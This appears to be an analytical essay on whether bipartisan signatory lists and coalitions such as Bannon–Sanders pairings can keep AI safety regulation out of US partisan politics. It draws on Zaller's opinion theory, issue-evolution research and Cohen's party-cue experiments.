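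The psychology professor Geoffrey Miller spoke to conservatives about AI risks at the National Conservatism conference in September 2025. In *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (geoffreymiller, 2025), he complained that most AI safety advocates lean left and ignore potential allies on the right. He had found that many people are oddly unconcerned about extinction, so he spent most of his talk on what superintelligence would do to education, work, marriage and religion even if humanity survived. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would never assimilate, and described AI developers as mostly "liberal Bay Area atheists".

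The commenter Kaj Sotala objected that Miller had demonized much of the AI safety community too, and that sympathetic listeners would now discount the people who had done the most work on the problem. Miller replied that regulation and treaties would not be enough without moral stigma. Sotala identified a real problem for mixed coalitions, since a conservative can show his audience that he is still one of them by attacking the people on the other half of the list. Bannon did a milder version of this at the assembly when he said "We're not doomers", as WKAR reported.

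Endorsers must have earned the audience's trust before they took up the cause, and for reasons unrelated to AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, helped build the conservative Tea Party movement and managed a Senate campaign for John Cornyn of Texas. Liron Shapira, a podcaster who has hosted Steinhauser, is a much weaker example. In *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*, Shapira explained that he had recently announced he was a Republican because AI safety was becoming tied to Democrats. He also called himself apolitical and said he had voted for both parties. His explanation was honest, but Republicans who hear it have little reason to treat him as one of their own.

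A conservative can give other conservatives permission to worry about AI risk without a liberal partner, and a partner might even weaken that permission. A Republican who would follow Bannon on his own may hesitate if Bannon appears on a program with Sanders. James Miller, a conservative Republican and economist at Smith College, makes his appeal without a liberal partner. *The dangers of AI partisanship* (WXXI News, 2026) reports that he has been urging other conservatives not to outsource their opinions on AI to "beltway elites".

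This mechanism can also only help people voice views they already hold. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans working on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. So a trusted conservative might free many people to complain about jobs but far fewer to call for a ban on superintelligence.

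If an endorser's permission works, followers should become more willing to state their view in public, even if their private opinions hardly change. It has failed if followers stay quiet, or if they keep their distance from the cause and start to distrust the endorser.

### Keeping either party from claiming or dismissing the cause

A visible pair is necessary here. If a Republican leader calls AI risk a left-wing scare, a reporter can ask him about Bannon, and Republicans can point to Josh Hawley's bills when a Democrat presents safeguards as her party's idea. Joe Allen, Bannon's former correspondent, told Nguyen that people who learn of poison in the water supply are mostly against it, "and it isn't partisan". Stewart made the same claim in the press release quoted in Slashdot's *Two Former US Congressmen Announce Fundraising for Candidates Supporting AI Regulation*.

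A left–right pairing works only if the public identifies each signatory with a side and that side's leaders cannot easily disown them. Bannon meets the first condition but is weaker on the second, since he holds no office and Trump does not need his vote.

The strong version of the claim, that neither party *can* dismiss the cause, has already proved false. In March 2026 Alan Minsky, head of the Progressive Democrats of America, told Nguyen that he could not foresee political opposition to the Pro-Human declaration from the left or the right. Six months later the president called efforts to curb AI a "SICK conspiracy", although Bannon had signed the superintelligence statement almost eleven months earlier.

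One party may also claim the cause as its own. Carson told Hindustan Times that "every single Democratic candidate who runs in 2028" will favor some kind of pause. If he is right and Republican candidates do not do the same, the issue will become a Democratic one despite his bipartisan work.

A weaker claim is more plausible, that the pairing makes the danger politically harder to dismiss but doesn't prevent dismissal. The day after Trump's "conspiracy" post, Vance said that AI firms "building Frankenstein" should stop, so the administration was not united in dismissing the danger. But there is no evidence that Vance was responding to Bannon or to any list. He may have been responding to voters, or to the prime-time television warnings of Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher.

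Opponents can also attack the coalition's backers instead of its signatories. Allen admitted that people already sort AI models by party, with Elon Musk's Grok as the "based" one and Anthropic's as the "woke" one, though he thought the distinction meaningless. Anthropic supports Public First Action, so a Republican who wants to dismiss Carson and Stewart can call their group the woke company's lobby, and Stewart's party membership would not rebut the charge. The weaker version would also be wrong if leaders lose no supporters by attacking the cause and reporters come to treat the signatories from those leaders' side as eccentrics.

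### Cover for legislators

Legislators have a practical reason to care who else supports a bill. Carson, who spent two terms in the House, told Roll Call that members are "overwhelmed by the sheer number of issues" and cannot be experts on everything. Such a member may want to know whether a bill is good, but she also wants to know whether voting for it is politically safe. A list of supporters from both left and right can help her judge that safety, even if it is little evidence that the bill is good.

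Randi Weingarten puts more emphasis on pressure. She told Nguyen that her teachers' union could push lawmakers only so far on child safety by itself, but that they would be nervous if it joined with other unions, religious organizations and some allies from across the aisle. Making it riskier for lawmakers to refuse is different from giving them political cover to agree, and a coalition could do one without the other. Carson claims both, arguing that the political risk now lies in ignoring voters' demand for safeguards.

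An endorsement gives a legislator political cover only if the endorser can reach the voters who might punish him. For a Republican in a safe seat, those are his primary voters. Bannon's approval could help him with them, but an opponent might use praise from Sanders in an advertisement. A Democrat in a safe seat has the reverse problem. Each legislator therefore needs the endorser from his own side and may prefer that voters forget the other one.

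Public First Action seems to be organized with this in mind. Carson and Stewart appear together, but the group has separate political action committees for supporting Republicans and Democrats, as well as a bipartisan one. Steinhauser also expects Republicans to get political cover from within their own party. He told Shapira that Republicans will come to see Hawley and Florida governor Ron DeSantis as "prophets" who were right early, and will look to them when shaping their own policies.

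If the lists provide political cover, Republicans with no record on AI should begin to sponsor bills and vote for them after people their voters trust have signed, and they should survive their primaries at least as often as similar colleagues who stayed out. If the only Republicans who appear were already fighting the technology companies, the lists have given cover to people who didn't need it. The absence of votes is harder to interpret, because when a leader keeps a bill off the floor, nobody can tell whether more members would have risked voting for it.

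## The case that party leaders, not signatories, decide where voters stand

Supporters of mixed lists expect voters to notice who signed and to care. An older body of research suggests that few will notice, and that those who follow politics closely will take their views on AI from their own party's leaders. A commentary from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, argues that campaigners on both the left and the right misjudge who influences whom. They spend heavily on winning over the public so that politicians will follow, although conflict between politicians does much to form public opinion.

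### Receiving, accepting and answering

The best-known theory behind this view comes from the political scientist John Zaller, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He assumes that people rarely hold fixed attitudes on particular policies. When asked, they put together an answer from whatever ideas come to mind.

The theory has four axioms, which Magazinnik quotes in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a set of MIT lecture slides. The more closely a person follows an issue, the more messages about it she hears and understands. She resists messages that conflict with her existing leanings, but only if she knows enough to see the conflict. Ideas she has thought about recently come to mind most easily. She answers a survey question by averaging the ideas that come to mind.

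Suppose, using invented numbers, that over a year Democratic leaders make 100 statements in favor of licensing powerful AI systems and Republican leaders make 100 against. An attentive voter hears 90 from each party, and an inattentive voter hears 12 from each. Both accept everything they hear from their own party. The attentive voter recognizes when a statement comes from the other party and accepts only 10 of those 90, while the inattentive voter often doesn't notice and accepts 8 of the 12.

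| Voter | Statements accepted for licensing | Statements accepted against | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive Democrat | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Attentive Republican | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Inattentive Democrat | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| Inattentive Republican | 8 | 12 | 40% |

The attentive pair end up 80 points apart and the inattentive pair only 20, even though each voter heard both sides equally. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare call this the polarization effect. When leaders agree, the theory instead predicts a "mainstream effect," in which more attentive voters in both parties are more supportive.

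Richard Nixon provided an unusually clean example in 1971, when he surprised the country by imposing wage and price controls. Commentators across the political spectrum approved. In *The mainstream and polarization effects*, a chapter of his book, Zaller reports that researchers happened to be surveying political activists at the time. Support among Republican activists rose from 37% to 82% almost overnight, too quickly for them to have reasoned their way to a new view of inflation. Democratic activists, who already tended to favor controls, hardly changed their views, and the general public became about 10 points more favorable over the following weeks.

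*What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012) gives an example of partisan opinion that independent reasoning does not explain. In 2007, when George W. Bush was running a budget deficit, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the deficit a very important problem. In 2011, when Barack Obama was running one, Republicans were more likely to. Both times, the gap was widest among the best informed. Independent reasoning is usually harder to rule out, because well-informed people may simply see more clearly what their values imply.

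The theory has failed some tests. In *The RAS Model*, Dobrzynska and Blais (2005) used interviews with 3,609 voters during the 1988 Canadian election, which the parties fought almost entirely over a free trade deal with the United States. Attentive voters were much more likely to know where the parties stood (65% of the most attentive third knew, against 30% of the least attentive third). But among voters who did know, the attentive were no more likely than the rest to take the position that matched their existing leanings. Among those inclined against the deal, the estimated probability of supporting it fell during the campaign by 66 points for the least attentive and 55 points for the most attentive.

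This counts against Zaller's claim about attention more than against the power of leaders, because opinion on the deal still followed party loyalty and prior views of the United States. If a campaign is intense enough, inattentive voters may divide along with everyone else. In that case, they may not help keep AI from becoming a partisan issue.

### From Congress to voters

Zaller's theory explains how individuals respond once leaders have taken sides. In *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution*, Carmines and Stimson (1986) used the case of racial desegregation to try to show how an issue changes the parties themselves, a process they call issue evolution. Politicians take distinct positions, the public comes to see the difference, people who care about the issue begin to like one party more and the other less, and finally the parties' supporters divide.

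They measured the first step with every relevant roll-call vote in Congress from 1945 to 1980, and the later steps with surveys. In 1945 Republicans in Congress were more liberal on race than Democrats, who were disproportionately southern. The parties in the Senate began to switch positions on race in 1959, after an election in which liberal Democrats replaced many liberal northern Republicans. Voters had not noticed by 1960. When a survey asked which party was more likely to see that Black Americans got fair treatment in jobs and housing, 23% said the Democrats, 21% the Republicans, and 56% saw no difference. The first sign of a new division among party supporters came in 1963.

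Carmines and Stimson estimated that the public shifted about four years after the Senate and two years after the House. Votes in Congress predicted later changes among voters, but that connection disappeared once the analysis included feelings toward the parties, as it should if leaders influence voters by changing those feelings. The division also kept growing through the 1970s, when race was no longer prominent in national politics.

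The four-year figure is uncertain because it comes from one issue and the surveys were mostly two years apart, so the analysis had to fill in the years between. It also leaves out presidents, whose behavior Carmines and Stimson could not measure as neatly as votes. Yet the Kennedy administration took up the civil rights movement's program in 1963, and voters may have been waiting for a president to act rather than slowly absorbing the Senate's record.

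Leaders also cannot divide the public over any issue they choose. Carmines and Stimson think politicians act first but "neither control nor manipulate" what follows, because they send out a huge number of signals and voters ignore most of them.

### What this implies for a list of names

Levendusky (2010) found that voters' opinions on different issues become more consistent with one another when party elites diverge. The study counts only elected officials with some control over policy as elites, which excludes the retired officials, broadcasters and celebrities who signed the superintelligence statement. None of them can commit a party to a position, and voters who want to know what Republicans think have better sources.

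Lists also make news only briefly, and the superintelligence statement gained relatively few signatures after its first ten days. A president can return to a subject whenever he likes, and others repeat what he says. Trump blamed the AI "hoax" on Democrats in September 2026, and by the end of that week David Sacks, an influential voice on AI in Trump's circle, had echoed the line at a Politico event, and JD Vance had called the industry's own pleas for regulation a "Trojan horse", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn't. Guess who's winning* (2026). Nicastro adds the Pentagon, congressional Republicans and executives at the defense contractor Palantir to those who spread the message, and says they soon settled on a shared justification, beating China.

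The attentive Republican in the invented example shows why a list can still look effective at first. Suppose she reads five statements on it in favor of licensing, from conservatives she trusts, and accepts them all. If no party leader has said anything yet, those five are all she has, and she will tell a pollster that she supports licensing. Once the leaders have made their 200 statements, the same five raise the share in favor only from 10% to 14%. Even that overstates the list's effect, because by then she read it some time ago and is less likely to think of it. A researcher who tested the list only before the leaders spoke would have found it highly effective.

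The public may still be near the start of this process on AI. An October 2026 AP-NORC poll, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling the technology. Similarly, 56% saw no difference between the parties on race in 1960, although that question was about where the parties stood, not which would do better. If voters again took four years to react, a split among leaders in 2026 would not show fully in polls until 2030, and until then campaigners could credit their signatory lists with keeping the issue nonpartisan. The delay could well be much shorter when a president is involved, as it was for Nixon's activists.

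### Rival leaders inside a party

The best reply to this argument begins with Zaller's definition of a leader, which is looser than Levendusky's. Zaller assumed that people mostly trust party leaders, but he also allowed for recognized spokespeople of the left or right, such as the singer Bono and the conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh. Bannon is much closer to Limbaugh than to Prince Harry. A factional leader with his own audience can give voters a rival cue, meaning a signal from their own side that contradicts the party's main leader. If the attentive Republican heard 50 statements from Bannon's program over the year instead of five, the share in favor would be 40%.

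Prominent Republicans disagree publicly about AI. Nicastro lists Tucker Carlson, Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis alongside Bannon as skeptics, and Hawley and DeSantis hold office. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) reported that, in the same week as Trump's posts, more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously. Telling a reporter this is much easier than voting against the president, but it means Republican voters are not hearing a single party line.

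This reply is a better argument for Bannon's influence than for the influence of the list he signed, because the repetition that makes him a plausible rival to Trump happens on his own show. A signatory who signs and then returns to other subjects gives Republicans almost nothing to weigh against a president's position.

A second reply is that leaders respond to opinion as well as lead it, and Zaller came to think that his book had neglected this. His 2012 essay discusses "latent opinion", the political scientist V. O. Key's term for what voters will think later, often at the next election, after events and the opposing party's attacks have influenced them. John F. Kennedy doubted that the United States could win in Vietnam but believed that voters would not re-elect him if he let it fall to communism. He apparently judged that trying to persuade them otherwise would not work. When politicians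 avoid positions they cannot persuade voters to accept, leadership looks more powerful than it is, because researchers can study only the cues that leaders chose to give.

That offers AI campaigners some comfort, because a Republican who expects voters to turn on him after an AI disaster has a reason to keep quiet now, whatever Trump says. But latent opinion also gives campaigners reason to be cautious about their polls. In September 2002, Gallup found that 79% of Americans favored invading Iraq if the United Nations supported it, and only 37% did if the UN opposed it. A month later, many Democrats voted to let Bush go to war without UN support. A party strategist told The Washington Post that every House Democrat in a tough race planned to do so. They apparently doubted that the majority in the polls would survive a Republican campaign calling them weak. A legislator could have the same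 doubt about a 70% majority for AI safeguards.

Zaller also changed his mind about who gets parties to take up new issues. His book had emphasized experts, but by 2012 he thought interest groups and activists mattered more, because they help decide whom a party nominates. On abortion, feminists gained that kind of influence among Democrats from 1976, and religious conservatives gained it among Republicans in the 1980s and 1990s. A teachers' union or a network of churches might do something similar on AI, but a celebrity signatory like the Duke of Sussex could not. If a coalition influences leaders this way, the organizations on its list matter much more than the celebrities because of what those organizations do in primaries.

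Even if leaders decide what voters tell pollsters, the opinions may be shallow. Zaller cites work by Gabriel Lenz, who found that people readily adopt their party's position during a campaign but give it little weight when they vote. Republicans could call AI risk a hoax in surveys and still re-elect senators who want to regulate AI. Lenz studied only a few cases over short periods, so this is far from certain.

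### Telling the two views apart

A small gap between the parties while their leaders are quiet fits both views. Telling the views apart requires surveys taken after leaders divide. These surveys must also test how much each respondent knows about politics, because totals by party would hide differences between more and less informed voters.

If party leaders decide where voters stand, the best-informed Republicans should move furthest toward Trump's position, but if rival cues work, some of them should resist. Zaller found something like this resistance among liberals during the Vietnam War. Between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war because the government's message was prominent enough to reach them. Highly informed liberals turned against it because they also heard the emerging antiwar message. If moderately informed Republicans similarly came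 to dismiss the danger of AI while the best informed remained worried, that would be strong evidence for rival cues, since simple loyalty to the president predicts the reverse.

It still would not show that signing a joint statement had any effect. To test for an effect, researchers would need to interview the same Republicans before and after they learned that someone they trusted had signed, and compare them with similar people who never heard about the signature. Comparing Bannon's regular listeners with other Republicans would be misleading, because people who distrust technology companies may have chosen his show for that reason.

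Whether leaders follow voters is harder to test. If Republican officials became more cautious about AI after opinion in their states had shifted, but before Trump changed course, that would suggest they were responding to voters. But a politician who acts on what he expects voters to think next year may change position before polls show a shift, and so appear to lead voters when he is following them. A sudden reversal made for reasons unrelated to public opinion would be more informative. If Trump endorsed binding limits on AI after a private briefing and most Republicans agreed with him within weeks, the skeptics would have good evidence that his endorsement influenced voters more than three years of signatory lists had.

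## The cases for working through one party or out of public view

If party leaders largely determine voters' positions, campaigners have two alternatives to a list of signatories from both left and right. They can win over one party's leaders and help that party take power, or try to get rules written before either party's leaders take much interest. People working on AI have argued for versions of both.

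### Making AI regulation a Democratic cause

In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) describes two camps that spent money in 2026 to elect supporters of AI regulation. Carson and Stewart's Public First network believes that both parties have to take responsibility for the issue. The other camp, which Gage calls the AI populists, wants to make accepting the industry's money a political liability and to make the Democrats the party that stands up to the industry.

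Tomorrow Together belongs to the populist camp. Rob Flaherty, who ran digital strategy for Joe Biden, and Karthik Ganapathy, a former communications director for Sanders, launched it in September 2026 as a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections. According to Raw Story's *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'* (2026), its first advertisements attacked four House Republicans who had backed a failed attempt to block state AI laws. Some warned that chatbots could manipulate children, and others mentioned data centers, lost jobs and "the end of the world". Ganapathy said Republicans were "on the wrong side of an 80-20 issue" and that attacking technology executives carried "zero risk".

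The progressive organizers Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix lead the Guardrails Alliance, which started in June 2026 with backing from technology workers and unions. Blavity's *Guardrails super PAC launches AI accountability* quotes Thomas describing an "autocratic takeover" by the Trump administration and the technology sector. But one of the candidates the group opposed in November was a Democrat, so it is less strictly partisan than her language suggests. It gets money from the American Federation of Teachers, which signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration alongside conservatives and evidently sees no need to choose between this approach and a left–right coalition.

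The argument for drawing a contrast between the parties is that worried voters need to know whom to vote for, and they cannot tell when Sanders and Bannon share a stage. Heer (2025) complained in *Corporate Democrats Are Foolishly Surrendering the AI Fight* that Democratic leaders were following the industry's money when voters wanted them to get tough. The Democratic data analyst David Shor told Politico that the first party to talk about AI in a "sci-fi register" would earn "enormous dividends".

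Flaherty thinks this has already happened. He said in ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) that the issue had been a "jump ball" at the start of the election cycle, and that Trump had since given Democrats the lead. But in the AP-NORC poll from October, few Americans thought either party had an advantage. Either the lead appeared within a month or Flaherty was describing what he hoped for. Democrats did win both houses of Congress in November, but an unpopular war and high gas prices that year make it hard to say how much AI helped them.

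Ganapathy's strategy may also shrink the 80–20 majority it relies on. If the two parties are the same size and 80% of their voters agree on something, at least 60% of Republicans must agree, even if every Democrat does. The opportunity exists because Republican leaders disagree with their own voters. Shor more or less conceded this when he told a Democratic conference in Denver that AI is a rare issue on which voters of both parties embrace regulation. But if Republicans learn from a few years of advertising that Democrats want regulation, some will probably change their minds, as Danish voters did when their parties reversed position, and the majority would shrink. Nicastro, a conservative critic of AI, fears that by 2028 each party's stance "may have ossified", with Republicans for AI and Democrats against it.

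The populists can fairly reply that Trump divided the parties in September and they are only exploiting the division. A party that loses can also change its position. After the election, Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, another signatory of the Pro-Human declaration, blamed Republicans for siding with "Big Tech and corporate plutocrats" (McHugh, Sutton and colleagues, *Big Tech goes down with GOP*). If enough Republicans come to agree with him, a campaign meant to sharpen the difference between the parties could end up reducing it. Carson seems to expect something like this, since he told Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*) that AI safety would be a litmus test for politicians from both parties in 2028.

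### What one party can pass alone

Some of the largest American laws of recent decades passed without any Republican votes. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 extended health insurance to millions of people, and the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 funded the country's biggest investment in clean energy. If Democrats had insisted on Republican partners, they probably would not have passed either law in a similar form.

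Republicans attacked both laws as soon as they could. In 2017 they came within one Senate vote of repealing parts of the health law, and later that year they removed its penalty for going uninsured. In 2025 they ended many of the clean-energy tax credits in a tax bill that had earlier included the ban on state AI laws. The health law survived largely because millions of people would have lost their coverage. A law requiring developers to test their models would have no such defenders, because people don't know when a safety test has saved them. It might therefore be easier to repeal than either the health law or the tax credits.

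Even passing such a law before 2029 would take Republican votes. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* points out that Trump keeps his veto until January of that year and that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A simple majority of senators can pass taxes and spending through a procedure called reconciliation, so Democrats could try to tax data centers that way, but they probably couldn't use it to license AI models. Trump could still veto the tax. The article gives bipartisan measures, such as children's online safety and limits on chip exports, the best odds of becoming law.

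The Democrats would also have to agree with one another. Hot Air's *The Two Trillion Dollar Question* (2026), a gleeful conservative commentary, quotes Rogé Karma of The Atlantic, who found that they "don't even agree on what problems need to be solved". Even on data centers, the easiest target, some candidates wanted developers to pay for their own electricity, some wanted local approval, and a few wanted to stop construction altogether. The industry has friends in the party too. By September 2026 Think Big, the Democratic arm of the industry's main super PAC, had intervened in 15 Democratic primaries, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*

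A Democratic majority in Congress would be useful even if it passed no new laws. It could refuse to override state AI rules, which would leave states with Democratic governments free to write their own. It could also hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Republican consent. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The one-party strategy therefore looks good for stopping federal preemption and exposing what companies do. It looks much less useful for passing a binding federal law that outlasts a change of government, and the coalition-builders are right that someone has to keep talking to Republicans.

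### What the left might lose by appearing with Bannon

Someone who shares Thomas's view of the Trump administration could object that joining Bannon, its former strategist, on a stage treats him as a responsible voice on AI. That may make him more respectable on everything else, including immigration and elections, even though he served four months in prison in 2024 for defying a subpoena from the committee investigating the January 6 attack on the Capitol. The same worry may explain Sanders's reluctance to share a stage with him.

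Campaigners hope that unexpected agreement will make people think better of their opponents, and critics fear that it will make Democrats think better of Bannon. The chatbot experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that such an effect would be small and might fade within weeks, which would limit both the harm and the benefit. The experiment also involved an anonymous partisan, whereas most Democrats presumably formed their opinion of Bannon long ago. He had a large audience before any AI campaigner invited him anywhere, so the respectability he gains is probably modest.

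*Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends such alliances by arguing that a broad movement needs "ideological discomfort". It says that a conservative president passed the Civil Rights Act because a movement pushed him, but that description fits Lyndon Johnson poorly. The Republican senators who helped break the filibuster would have been a better example, though they differ from Bannon in that they had votes the bill needed.

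Another complaint is that a text Bannon can sign must leave out much of what the left wants. The 2025 superintelligence statement contains nothing about wages, discrimination, electricity bills or the surveillance of immigrants, and a progressive group that promotes it has less time for those issues. This dilution is a smaller problem when people only share a platform. The bill that Sanders unveiled soon after the assembly contained no visible concession to the right. Dilution becomes serious again when the two camps have to write a bill together, as the sponsors of the Kids Online Safety Act did.

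Putting the left's demands back in makes the coalition more worthwhile for progressives but gives some conservatives a reason to leave. The evidence here is only a comment under a Transformer article, in which a reader argued that extinction and mass unemployment could alarm Trump's supporters if campaigners described them in conservative terms, but not as one more item in a "lefty-activist omnicause". The same reader doubted that a purely left-wing movement could move a right-wing administration.

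### Keeping the issue technical

The other strategy is to pass AI measures without a public campaign. Experts draft a reporting requirement, committee staff put it into a larger bill, and most members vote for the bill without hearing much about the requirement. Gage calls the people who work this way "Pragmatists" and says they shape bill text rather than campaigns. National Law Review notes that Congress could include AI measures in spending bills or the annual defense authorization, which it almost always passes.

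Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, has argued against public campaigning, though not for secrecy. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), he wrote that the push for a popular movement was well funded and "quite likely to do more harm than good". He compared it to summoning spirits that the field could not control. Movements simplify, but the right policy on a fast-changing technology may be complicated and may change within a year. A movement that the field has organized and paid for also invites the charge of astroturfing, or passing off a funded campaign as a spontaneous one.

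One participant in the discussion of the essay, *Interesting post but I think it can be easily misunderstood*, took the astroturfing point further, arguing that the charge would discredit people who are genuinely concerned. On this view, organizers don't need to build a movement if the public is already angry, and shouldn't build one if they would have to manufacture it. Another reader doubted that changing its demands would weaken a populist movement. That seems right about populism, but a movement that survives by changing its demands may not end up with the ones its founders wanted.

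Leicht is also wary of courting both parties. In a subtitle in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, he warns that "transparent political opportunism" can hurt AI policy on both sides of the aisle. A coalition that warns conservatives about godless engineers and progressives about billionaires runs this risk, because each audience can read what the other was told. Yet in *The Devil You Know*, Leicht supports part of the case for a coalition by attributing the right's attacks on AI safety advocates partly to the absence of any "AI safety senators" in the Republican Party. Republicans can attack people who have no allies in the party without starting a fight within it, but attacking fellow Republicans who dislike technology would start one. Experts who work out of public view therefore need some visible Republican allies to avoid being attacked.

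*A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* (2013), by the Yale law professor Dan Kahan, gives a reason to be wary of publicity itself. It compares two vaccines against sexually transmitted viruses. Health officials added the hepatitis B vaccine to routine childhood shots in the 1990s with little political argument, and most parents heard about it from a doctor. Soon after the HPV vaccine, which prevents cervical cancer, was approved in 2006, its manufacturer campaigned for state legislatures to require it for schoolgirls. Many parents first heard about it through a political fight, and their beliefs about its safety came to depend on their political side. The comparison is only suggestive, because the hepatitis B vaccine went mostly to babies and the HPV vaccine to girls approaching adolescence.

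Whether an AI model can help someone make a pathogen is also a factual question. On Kahan's account, even a balanced pair of politicians could do harm by teaching people to ask what the one on their side thinks about it. But in an earlier experiment on the HPV vaccine, he and his colleagues found that people were less divided when advocates argued for the side people didn't expect them to take. If a question has already become political, an unexpected ally may be the best way to reduce the division.

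AI campaigners should also worry that quiet work benefits AI companies. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared the rules on hostile takeovers in several rich countries. When voters paid little attention, the managers of large companies usually got the rules they wanted, because they understood the subject and lawmakers deferred to them. Public attention weakened that advantage. AI companies would start with the same advantage, because they know far more about their models than any legislative committee does.

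A climate measure shows the promise and limits of this approach. In December 2020 Trump signed a spending bill that required an 85% cut, over 15 years, in a group of powerful greenhouse gases used for cooling. Few voters noticed, and Republicans who opposed most climate policy voted for it. But American manufacturers had asked for the rule, partly because they were already making the replacements. An AI rule that the leading companies want could pass the same way, but one they oppose would need either a legislator willing to fight them in private or voters willing to punish legislators who don't fight them.

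The larger difficulty is that AI is no longer obscure. The introduction to ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis*, a 2026 interview with Leicht, describes protests against data centers spreading across the country and public attention that felt very different from six months before. In an NBC exit poll reported in MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. The Blaze's *Don't be fooled by Bernie Sanders* (2026) cites another survey in which they ranked 19th among issues, so voters may care less than the exit poll suggests. But the president posts about AI himself, and a staff member can't get a licensing rule through unnoticed when the White House is looking for one.

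Some advocates think quiet work was never enough. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, another forum post, compares even the cleverest policy available under present politics to a spiderweb in front of a Boeing 747, and wants a movement to make a pause politically thinkable. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a response to an attack whose perpetrator had drawn on the same warnings of doom, blames experts for raising the alarm before they had a broad coalition that could turn fear into political action. If that diagnosis is right, staying quiet now would not calm frightened people, who would find other leaders or have no leaders at all.

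Experts can still do a lot out of public view once Congress has decided to act. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants a federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to write enforceable safety standards. Voters may have strong views on whether such standards should exist, but few will follow an argument over what counts as a reportable incident.

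## Survey experiments on who endorses a policy

A researcher can measure the effect of an endorsement by describing the same policy to several groups of people, naming different supporters to each group, and comparing their answers. If she assigns people to the groups at random, any large difference in the answers comes from the names.

An endorsement could raise average support for a policy, narrow the gap in support between the parties, or lead people to pay more attention to the arguments. Accounts of these experiments often do not distinguish these effects, although a campaign can achieve one without the others. A campaign to keep AI risk out of party politics mainly needs to narrow the gap.

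### One welfare plan, different backers

For *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen recruited 48 liberal and 31 conservative students who felt strongly about welfare. He showed each student what looked like a newspaper report on a state welfare plan. One plan paid a family with one child almost $800 a month, plus full medical insurance, food stamps and two years of college tuition. The other paid $250 a month, offered only partial insurance and stopped after a year and a half. No real program was more generous than the $800 plan or harsher than the $250 one.

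Some students read that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan, and others read the reverse. Both versions included made-up quotations from politicians. The students then rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favor). In the table, the average gives liberals and conservatives equal weight, and the gap is the liberals' rating minus the conservatives'.

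| Plan | Backers | Liberals | Conservatives | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | Democrats | 5.22 | 2.38 | 3.80 | 2.84 |
| Generous | Republicans | 3.75 | 6.13 | 4.94 | −2.38 |
| Harsh | Democrats | 5.70 | 3.00 | 4.35 | 2.70 |
| Harsh | Republicans | 2.55 | 4.86 | 3.71 | −2.31 |

Liberals supported the harsh plan when Democrats did, and conservatives supported the lavish one when Republicans did. Cohen found no direct effect of the plan's content in either group.

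Each plan did better on average when the unexpected party backed it, which he had not predicted. The gain came entirely from the endorsers' own side. When Republicans rather than Democrats backed the generous plan, conservatives' ratings were 3.75 points higher and liberals' were 1.47 points lower. The gap between the two groups stayed almost as wide but changed direction. This result suggests that if the whole Republican Party took up AI safeguards, average support would rise, but the safeguards would become a Republican cause.

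The conservatives who read that Democrats backed the plan also learned that one in ten House Republicans supported it. They still opposed it, with an average rating of 2.69. Cohen did not test a version with no Republican supporters, so the dissenters may have raised support a little, but they clearly did not outweigh the other nine in ten House Republicans.

In a second study, 54 liberal students rated the plans, some without any party information. Students without that information preferred the generous plan, 4.75 to 3.31, so they could tell the plans apart. The preference reversed among students who read that Democrats backed the harsh plan or that Republicans backed the generous one, with ratings of 5.00 for the harsh plan and 3.20 for the generous one. Students who said they knew a lot about welfare followed their party just as much as the others. In Zaller's theory, attention matters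 partly because attentive people hear more cues, but an experiment presents the cue to attentive and inattentive people alike.

Cohen's remaining studies looked at how the students were thinking. Conservatives who saw both plans side by side read them closely, remembering about ten details whether or not they were also told which party backed which plan. In the last study, 49 liberals read about a job-training program and wrote an editorial that they believed would reach policymakers. With no party information, 76% wrote in favor. When the report added that Democrats opposed the program and Republicans supported it, 71% wrote against it. Students who were told the parties' positions were more likely to imagine menial, badly paid work, while the others tended to imagine good training and decent wages.

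Many AI proposals can be reinterpreted in the same way. A Republican may picture licensing as something like an aircraft inspection if she hears that her party supports it, but as Bannon's cartel if she hears that Democrats want it. Cohen expected party influence to be weaker on subjects such as abortion, where people already know what the policy means to them, but few people know that yet about AI licensing.

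The students also denied that party had influenced them. On a seven-point scale, they rated the influence of the proposal's details at 5.71 and the influence of what a typical Democrat or Republican believes at 3.25. A campaign therefore can't find out whether Bannon's name influences voters by asking them.

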